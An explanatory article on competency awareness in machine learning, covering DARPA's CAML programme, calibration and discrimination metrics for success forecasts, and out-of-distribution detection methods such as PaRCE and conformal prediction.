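# Competency awareness in machine learning: explaining strategies, knowing limits and predicting performance

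## What competency awareness is and how it is scored

Competency awareness is a machine-learning system's ability to assess its own competence and strategy and to express both in a form people understand. A machine-learning system is software that learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Its competence is how well it does a given task under given conditions. A condition is any feature of the situation, such as darkness or rain, that affects the system's behaviour or performance. The term "competency awareness" came into wider use through Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a research programme announced in January 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense.

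Developers usually measure such systems by their average score on a test set, which does not show whether a system will succeed in a particular situation. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Of these images, 900 were taken in daytime and 100 at night, and the classifier gets 846 of the daytime images right (94%) but only 54 of the night images (54%). The 90% figure is almost useless to someone using the classifier at night. It also depends on the mix of images in the test set. With equal numbers of day and night images, the same classifier would score 74%.

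The numbers are made up, but engineers do meet the problem. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) uses a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, and gives darkness as an example of a condition that may make the network misjudge the distance to an embankment. Reporting separate scores for day and night would help if someone had thought of lighting beforehand and collected enough night images. But ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and few test sets have enough examples of each.

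The night-time classifier lacks three abilities that its user needs and that such systems normally do not have. It cannot explain its strategy, meaning its recurring way of carrying out the task, as opposed to a single action. It cannot recognise its limits, so it labels an image unlike anything in its training data as readily as a familiar one. And it cannot predict how well it will perform in a new situation. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly flag a scene as unfamiliar but be unable to predict how well it will perform there, or it might estimate its success rate well from past records but be unable to explain how it does the task.

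Competence also depends on what someone wants from the system. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines an autonomous agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours an evaluator expects it to have in order to carry out tasks to a desired standard. A delivery robot that arrives on time nineteen times in twenty may be competent to carry groceries but not blood for a transfusion. The paper adds that most research on explaining algorithms assumes the agent can already do its assigned task. On this view, explaining an agent's decision does not show whether anyone should have given it the task.

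### How DARPA framed the problem

DARPA's *CAML*, the programme's public summary, says that current systems can do well in contexts similar to those they learned in. However, it says they cannot communicate their task strategies, how complete their training is for a given task, the factors that may influence their actions, or how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions.

Without that information, users have to fall back on verification and validation, which means checking a system against its requirements before it goes into service. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a transcription of DARPA's call for proposals, calls this increasingly unrealistic for end users because both the learning systems and the places where they operate have become too complex. Human operators must therefore do the work of mediating the machine's actions. DARPA considered this problem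 especially serious in military work, where the stakes are high and conditions change fast.

The call for proposals went out on 19 February 2019. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* reported the resulting contracts, worth about 21 million dollars: 6 million for Raytheon BBN Technologies, 5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, 4.9 million for BAE Systems and 4.7 million for SRI International. DARPA planned three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations. The programme was still listed in March 2023, when the U.S. Department of Defense's *CAML* (2023) named Lael Rudd as project lead. DARPA now marks it as complete.

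DARPA divided the work into four technical areas, which build on each other.

A system would start by building a memory of its experiences, discovering and recording the conditions it met during operation. A user would specify some of these conditions, such as rain, before learning began, and the system would have to find the others itself. Jiangying Zhou, the DARPA manager who ran the programme at its start, compared this to the way people remember when they did a task well and when they failed, and connect their skills with the circumstances. In her interview for Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020), she described the aim as building this capacity into the learning system itself, as "a form of meta-learning".

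Next came task strategies, for which the system was to analyse its own behaviour, summarise it into general patterns, and work out what those patterns depend on. The solicitation's example, for a self-driving car, is the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." The rule is much shorter than a log of every throttle and brake command, and a passenger can understand it. An engineer can check it by counting how often the car slowed down on dirt roads and how often it slowed down elsewhere. The analysis also helps determine what the memory should record. If the car behaves differently on dirt, road surface is a condition worth recording, even if no user asked for it.

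The third area covered competency statements, in which the system reports its strategy and expected performance under stated conditions. These statements draw on both the memory and the strategies. The fourth area was to demonstrate the results on Defense Department platforms. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* (2019) lists uncrewed ground vehicles that carry supplies, surveillance drones, and mission-planning software among the candidates. In one proposed test, a person would ask several image-recognition systems which of them is best at identifying a particular kind of subject, such as cars and trucks.

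According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, which reprints much of the solicitation, DARPA wanted a general method that would let a commander choose between machines, decide how much autonomy to grant one, and know when to supervise it. It did not want solutions handcrafted for a single application, and it put the development of new machine-learning platforms outside the programme's scope. Avionics International describes the objective as more about informing operators than approving systems for use.

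Under the same solicitation, CAML would score how accurately the machine communicated its competency, not how people perceived that competency. This makes sense because a programme that scored impressions would reward a fluent, confident and false statement that could impress test subjects. But the choice leaves half of the stated goal unmeasured. DARPA wanted to turn machines from tools into trusted partners, and a person can ignore, misunderstand or place too much trust in even an accurate statement. A high score under CAML's rules is therefore evidence that the machine's statements are accurate, but it doesn't show whether people and the machine work well as partners.

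### Trust, and the choice between two cars

The standard terms for how people can go wrong in relying on a system come from research on automation. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour that may follow from it. From here on, this report uses "calibrated trust" to mean reliance that matches what the system can do. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named the two ways reliance can fail to match. Misuse is over-reliance, as when a driver stops watching the road because the car has steered well so far. (In debates on AI policy, "misuse" usually means use with bad intent, which is not the meaning here.) Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, as when an operator switches off a mostly reliable alarm after a few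 false ones. They also wrote of abuse, where designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

Israelsen and colleagues trace misuse, disuse and abuse to systems that cannot report the limits of their competence to people. People are good at inferring what someone can do from seeing them do something related. For example, a person who recognises a pedestrian in sunshine will nearly always recognise one at dusk. This inference fails with machines, which succeed and fail in different ways from people. DARPA went further and claimed that trust depends on competency awareness. That claim needs separate testing. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people choose better when they have accurate information about competence, and DARPA gave a small example of this.

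In DARPA's programme announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), Zhou imagines a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in these conditions it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy and that it has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. The announcement concludes that the rider could make an informed decision with this information, but it does not say which car to take.

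Part of the answer is arithmetic. Assume that the 90% car was right in 900 of 1,000 attempts and the 99% car in 98 of 99. Any such record involves some luck, and a confidence interval gives the range of underlying accuracies that fit the record reasonably well. The textbook formula, which takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts the same margin, works badly near 100%: for 98 of 99 it gives a range that runs up to 101%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* attempts it is

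$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 90% car comes out at about 88.0% to 91.7%, and the 99% car at about 94.5% to 99.8%. The shorter record gives the wider range, as one would expect, but the ranges do not overlap. Even 66 correct out of 67, the shortest record that rounds to 99%, gives a range that starts at 92.0%. So the 99% car has the better record, and a rider who preferred the other one simply because it had more experience would be making a mistake.

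The calculation assumes, however, that the attempts were independent draws from one pool of situations and that tonight's ride comes from the same pool. Neither assumption is safe. If the 99% car made its 99 attempts during two evenings of drizzle on one well-lit street, the attempts are far from independent and are weak evidence of how it would drive in a downpour on an unlit road. The car with 1,000 attempts has probably driven in more kinds of rainy night, though the number alone does not guarantee it. Because "at night in the rain" covers a great many situations, the system would also need some measure of how closely the recorded ones resemble the one ahead. This is why DARPA asked for a memory of conditions as well as a tally of successes.

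A single accuracy figure for telling people from objects also combines two different errors, braking for a litter bin and failing to brake for a child. A rider would want those two rates separately, and might reasonably choose the less accurate car if nearly all its errors were needless braking. The evaluator's standard applies here too, so the statement has to report performance on what the user cares about.

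The programme produced short statements of this kind. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) includes samples from the company's MindfuL software. Like Zhou's, they contain a condition, a number of past attempts and a success rate.

### Scoring what a system reports

Suppose a system does issue such statements. To find out whether they are any good, one has to compare them with what happened, and different parts of a statement call for different comparisons. Planer and Sierchio, who worked on BAE Systems' part of CAML, list four measures:

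- Coverage is how well the competency-aware system identifies the conditions that control competence.
- Correctness is the share of trials in which it predicted the strategy correctly.
- Fidelity concerns the performance estimate, and asks how often that estimate falls within the band one would expect given the conditions.
- Reliability is how often the underlying machine meets requirements that an operator has set, for instance that in sunshine it must detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them.

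Unlike the other measures, reliability measures whether the work gets done. A system could raise its reliability by handing every hard case to a human. The operator may want exactly that, but the score then reflects the combined performance of the system and the human. Correctness is also limited, because a system can correctly predict which of its behaviour patterns will occur without faithfully explaining what determined its output.

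The rest of the scoring concerns predictions of success, for which there are well-developed tools, many of them older than machine learning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates in-advance confidence, a system's estimate of its chance of success before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives once it has produced an answer. Only in-advance confidence can help someone decide whether to give the system the task. The same formulas apply to both, so readers need to know which kind a reported score describes in order to interpret it.

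**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated system gives 80%, about 80% succeed. (This is a property of the machine's numbers. Calibrated trust is a property of the person's reliance, and either can exist without the other.) The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between stated probability and actual success rate in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

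$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - q_k|$$

Here *p* is the stated probability in bin *k*, *q* the success rate in that bin, and *w* the bin's share. Zero is perfect.

Barkan and colleagues compute **overconfidence** as the mean predicted success rate minus the true success rate. A system that predicts 82% on average and succeeds 60% of the time is overconfident by 22 percentage points. Because this compares averages, overestimates and underestimates cancel, and a system can have zero overconfidence even if nearly all its individual predictions are bad.

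**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The common score for it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would not change it.

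**The Brier score** takes in both properties. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well one can foresee the successes and failures of language models, uses it to grade assessors, which are separate models that predict whether a given system will succeed on a given task instance. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

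$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

These measures can disagree, as the following example shows. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and solves 60. A constant forecaster gives every task a 60% chance of success. A sorting forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of the 60 tasks the system later solves and 70% to each of the 40 it fails.

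| Measure | Constant forecaster | Sorting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted success rate | 60% | 82% |
| Actual success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 22 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.202 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between tasks, because it gives the same probability to both tasks in each of the 2,400 possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one. The sorting forecaster ranks all 2,400 pairs correctly, but its probabilities are far off, since the tasks it rates at 70% never succeed. Its calibration error (34 points) exceeds its overconfidence (22 points) because it is slightly underconfident about the tasks it rates at 90%, all of which succeed, and this partly offsets its overconfidence about the failed tasks when the two are averaged.

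The Brier score prefers the sorting forecaster, 0.202 to 0.24, and one can work out why. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Within a bin where the forecaster states *p* and a share *q* of tasks succeed, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Multiplied out, that is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The left-hand part is zero only when the stated probability matches the frequency. This is what makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, and shading the number up or down can only hurt. Averaging over the bins, and writing *ȳ* for the overall success rate, gives three terms:

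$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, which is unrelated to the CAML measure of the same name, is calibration error. It is the average of (*p* − *q*)² over the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Resolution is the average of (*q* − *ȳ*)², weighted in the same way. It measures discrimination because it grows as the forecaster separates tasks into groups with different success rates. Uncertainty is *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) and depends only on the tasks. Reliability, resolution and uncertainty are 0, 0 and 0.24 for the constant forecaster, and 0.202, 0.24 and 0.24 for the sorting forecaster. The sorting forecaster therefore gains more from separating the tasks than it loses from its inflated forecasts.

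*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the score to Brier in 1950 and the split to Murphy in 1973. Weather forecasters have used the split for decades, but according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), machine-learning practitioners mostly have not. It objects that they routinely report a single Brier figure, which mixes discrimination with calibration. Practitioners are also often advised to report AUROC and expected calibration error side by side. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) instead favours proper scores, because they put both properties on one scale, which shows whether a small loss of discrimination is worth a large gain in calibration. The two positions are compatible, since one can report both the total score and its parts.

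Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on whether anyone can correct the forecasts. The sorting forecaster is easy to correct. An engineer with some past results would notice that it gives 90% for successes and 70% for failures, and could relabel those outputs as 100% and 0%, bringing the Brier score on these tasks down to 0. The constant forecaster gives the same output for every task, so relabelling can't separate its successes from its failures, which is a reason to put discrimination first.

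It fails when a person takes the forecasts at face value. Suppose each solved task earns one point and each failed attempt loses two, so that an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. Someone who follows the constant forecaster sees 60% for every task, attempts none, and ends with zero. Someone who follows the sorting forecaster sees at least 70% for every task, attempts all 100, and ends with 60 − 80 = −20. The sorting forecaster leads to the worse result despite its perfect AUROC and better Brier score. With the relabelled numbers, the same person would attempt only the 60 solvable tasks and end with +60. An overconfident system's forecasts can therefore contain all the information a user needs and still do harm until someone checks them against the system's record.

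*PredictaBoard* points out that the scale of the Brier score depends on the success rate. A forecaster that always states the overall success rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 at a success rate of 60% but 0.0475 at 95%. On the easier tasks, this constant forecast therefore scores much better than the sorting forecaster's 0.202, even though it does not distinguish between tasks. A ranking should not combine Brier scores from tests with different success rates unless it also reports the calibration and resolution terms.

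## Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A system's record can help correct its forecasts only for the kinds of situation the record covers. In other situations, the system first has to detect that the situation is new. An input is out of distribution if it differs in kind from the system's training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs to label images "cat" or "dog" might receive a cartoon of a cat, which it may well label correctly. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the training data lacked, such as an aeroplane, so neither of the classifier's labels is correct.

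### Why output probability is a poor guide

A classifier's last layer computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability usually serves as the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on *d*, the first logit minus the second, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

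Suppose a classifier has a single input *x* and a logit difference of 2*x*, and all its training examples lay between −2 and 2, with the first class mostly above zero and the second mostly below. At *x* = 1 its confidence is 0.88, which is reasonable where the two classes overlap a little. At *x* = 10 its confidence is above 0.99999, though no training example lay near 10. Confidence depends only on how far an input is from the boundary between the classes at zero, so it does not show whether the input is near any training examples.

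Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in a very common family of neural networks. ReLU networks combine linear operations with a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *α*. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave a region and come back to it, and because there are finitely many, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on each logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit pulls away from the others, so that

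$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty}\ \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where *f* with index *k* is the logit of class *k*. The result holds for almost every *x*, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. Temperature scaling, a standard cure for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant, does not help. Halving the logit in the example above still leaves a confidence above 0.9999 at *x* = 10.

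The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up for ever, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from the collection, but still 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. When they adjusted the noise slightly to raise the confidence, it reached 100%. They then trained a second network to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted in this way. Its confidence on both kinds of noise fell to about 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and it classified CIFAR-10 photographs as well as the first network did. But training on noise did not help with photographs of other kinds of object, from the related collection CIFAR-100, on which both networks had an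 average confidence of 76%.

Changing the network's design can also prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates those of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data. This does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs that lie close to familiar ones, which most detection methods are designed to detect.

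### Five kinds of detector

The oldest of the common methods uses the model's output probability as a measure of confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel observed that confidence tends to be higher on correctly classified inputs than on misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. A developer can therefore choose a threshold and reject every input whose confidence falls below it. This works even if all the probabilities are too high, because only their order matters. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. In an early test, it cut the share of unfamiliar images that got past the detector from 34.7% to 4.3%.

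Li and colleagues object that confidence scores reflect uncertainty about which label to choose, not about whether any label applies. Choosing a better threshold cannot correct the mistakes this causes. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs may give a low score to a blurred photograph of a cat, which is familiar but ambiguous, and a high score to an aeroplane that happens to have the features it uses to tell the two animals apart.

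Another approach is to measure distance. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer. A developer can record the features of the training examples, find the centre and spread of each class, and flag inputs that lie far from every centre. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training data varied little in that direction. (BAE Systems' MindfuL software also has a similarity score, but it applies to whole environments.) Measuring distance works only if the features capture what is new about the input, and nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task does not need. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected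 from guessing. In larger networks, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

One can also model the density of the training data and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability. This seems a more direct test of whether an input is unfamiliar, but such models have sometimes assigned higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

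A developer can instead train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and flag the inputs on which they disagree. The networks should agree where training data is plentiful and can differ elsewhere. But they may also agree on unfamiliar inputs, which would then go unflagged. Five versions of the one-input classifier with logit differences between 1.8*x* and 2.2*x* would all have a confidence above 0.9999999 at *x* = 10, so this method would not flag that input.

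Finally, a detector can use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on familiar images should rebuild similar images well and different ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input.

### PaRCE, a competency score for images

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, combine reconstruction error with the classifier's own output to estimate the probability that a classification is correct. (The name stands for probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation.) They start from an inequality. Write *D* for the event that an image comes from the same distribution as the training data. Then

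$$P(\text{correct}\mid X)\ \ge\ P(\text{correct}\mid X, D)\,P(D\mid X)$$

because the right-hand side leaves out every case in which the classifier gets an unfamiliar image right. The classifier's confidence supplies the first factor on the right. For the second, Pohland and Tomlin train an autoencoder that mirrors the classifier's structure. They run it on familiar images that they had kept out of training, and record the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the reconstruction error for each class. A new image with reconstruction error *ℓ* gets the score

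$$\hat\rho = \hat p_{\max}\sum_c \hat p_c\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell-2\mu_c}{\sigma_c}-z\right)\right)$$

where the *p̂* are the classifier's probabilities, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is an adjustable constant. Suppose every class has *μ* = 0.04 and *σ* = 0.02, *z* is 0, and the classifier's confidence is 95%. An image with a typical error of 0.04 scores 0.95 × 0.977, or about 0.93. With an error of 0.10 the score falls to 0.95 × 0.159, or 0.15, although the classifier is just as confident.

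Pohland and Tomlin choose *z* so that the average score on the held-out images equals the classifier's accuracy on them. This makes overconfidence roughly zero on familiar images, but they use no unfamiliar images to choose *z*.

They tested the score on three datasets meant to resemble what an outdoor robot might meet. In the first, the classifier trained on images of an empty lunar surface, and the unfamiliar images contained astronauts and buildings. The second used German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, with 20 km/h signs as the unfamiliar class. The third used forest and grass in a park, with the area around a pavilion as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and from misclassified familiar ones.

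| Method | Lunar: unfamiliar | Lunar: wrong | Signs: unfamiliar | Signs: wrong | Park: unfamiliar | Park: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

PaRCE is clearly the best at detecting unfamiliar images in the lunar and park data. On the speed signs it ties with plain output probability, which takes about a thousandth of the time to compute. A 20 km/h sign looks much like a 30 km/h sign, so an autoencoder can presumably rebuild it fairly well. ODIN, which was very successful in 2017, scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the unfamiliar images in these three datasets, about the same as guessing.

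PaRCE can also score parts of an image, using a second network that fills in missing segments. The network's error on each segment shows whether that segment is unfamiliar. The AUROC for picking out unfamiliar pixels was 0.98 on the lunar images but 0.74 on the park images, where Pohland and Tomlin suspect that the segmentation software did poorly.

### Gradual drift and conformal guarantees

Many changes are gradual and involve no new object, such as dusk falling or dirt building up on a lens. Accuracy may then fall faster than confidence, so that a well-calibrated classifier becomes overconfident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared a large set of uncertainty methods under such shifts. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Recalibrating on familiar data did not solve the problem, and ensembles performed best.

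Pohland and Tomlin studied drift by changing the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation and noise of familiar images. They grouped the changes by how much they reduced accuracy, then checked whether each method's scores could separate the groups. PaRCE separated changes that left accuracy above 90% from those that pushed it below 50% with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.57 to 0.80 for output probability. On the speed signs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.31, so it tended to rate the low-accuracy images as more familiar than the high-accuracy ones. Even with PaRCE, a threshold that caught 95% of the low-accuracy images would also flag between 68% and 77% of the high-accuracy ones.

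Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, offers a guarantee that holds however bad the classifier is. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and promises that the set will contain the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%. An engineer sets aside some labelled examples, for instance 99, and gives each a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new input, the set includes every label whose strangeness would be no higher than the cut-off. In general, with *n* examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score, and

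$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

where *C* is the set for the new input and *Y* its correct label.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. Whenever it is, the correct label is in the set.

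A new situation breaks this assumption. If all 99 examples are daytime images and the new one comes from a dark road, its score will probably rank near the top, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The output may not show this. An input from an unseen class is worse, because the prediction set can never contain its correct label. Some versions of conformal prediction correct for a shift, but only if someone knows or can estimate how the mix of inputs has changed.

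The guarantee also applies only to the average over all inputs. As with the overall accuracy of the day-and-night classifier, the success rate at night can be much lower.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

All these methods learn what is familiar and are meant to detect everything else. Zhen Fang and colleagues examined whether this can work in principle in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They define detection as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can do this in the most general setting, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

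Suppose a detector of unfamiliar inputs is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and a few of the dogs look like foxes. If the unfamiliar inputs will be aeroplanes, the best detector accepts fox-like animals. If they will mostly be foxes, the best detector rejects fox-like animals, even though this means wrongly rejecting a few dogs. The training data is identical in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which must fall short in at least one of them, and more photographs of cats and dogs would not fix this.

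Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. The longer treatment, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It also gives conditions under which detection works, including image tasks where the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Its practical advice is to design different detectors for different settings instead of looking for a universal one.

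Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the theory had become too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. The earlier definition of learnability requires a single rate of improvement that holds for every case. If the amount of data needed can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive. This is of limited help to an engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be, and so does not know how much data is enough.

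The same gap appears when engineers have to argue that a product is safe. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that they can measure a detector's false-alarm rate, since they have plenty of familiar inputs, but cannot put an absolute figure on its hit rate without a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. They can, however, quantify the hit rate of simple checks on known conditions. In the paper's example, half of all cases outside a component's intended use arise because the vehicle has left Germany, and the system can detect that 99% of the time. This check alone catches 49.5% of the out-of-scope cases without a model of what foreign roads look like.

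### Detection in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test for detectors of unfamiliar images. Most earlier tests took their unfamiliar images from outside ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This test uses mislabelled images from ImageNet-1k's own validation set, such as a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Trained annotators agreed that 655 of these showed something outside the 1,000 classes. Another 962 did belong to one of the classes, and the annotators could not reach a verdict on the remaining 980.

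The test sets each detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then measures the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepts. (The false-alarm figures for PaRCE above count the opposite error, familiar images that the detector flags.) Random guessing would accept 95%. With EVA02-L, the most accurate ImageNet classifier in the study, the best of 21 detection methods for each test accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO (a carefully cleaned earlier benchmark) and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. The lowest Fi-ImageNet-1k figure for any other ImageNet classifier was 64.4%.

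Models that match images with text did better when they also had a list of labels for things outside the 1,000 classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list about 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, the best model accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, the best model accepted only 6.0%. The model's features evidently contain enough information to separate these images, but the model has to be told what to look for, which fits the theory well.

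These images are deliberately difficult, and all of them had already fooled human labellers, so a system in ordinary use would probably encounter easier ones. For the same reason, we can learn little about near misses from the very low error rates on older tests.

Results for systems that act are similarly mixed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple game in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. Corrupted observations and sudden regime switches were easy to detect. Changes in how the craft responds to its controls were harder, and the detector that did best on them involved a trade-off between how well it detected them and how quickly.

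### When most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 68% of the alarms would be right. If only 1% were unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of the alarms to be right. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The EVA02-L result on Fi-ImageNet-1k corresponds to a detector that flags 35% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of its input images were unfamiliar and as difficult as these, fewer than 7% of its alarms would be right.

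Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after each alarm. A car that slows down slightly each time loses a little time, but an operator who has to investigate 590 alarms to find 95 real ones may start ignoring them, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failures

Users usually care about novelty only because it may lead to failure, but systems often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. For example, a system might receive 100 unfamiliar inputs and 900 familiar ones, and get 30 of the unfamiliar ones and 45 of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar inputs. It would catch the 30 errors among them, miss the other 45, and reject 70 correct answers.

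Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a monitor by whether it discards the model's wrong predictions. They call inputs that a particular model cannot handle "out of model scope", and their experiments show that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, also distinguishes novel inputs from those outside the model's scope. Many existing detectors can be used for either kind of input, but they need a separate score for each.

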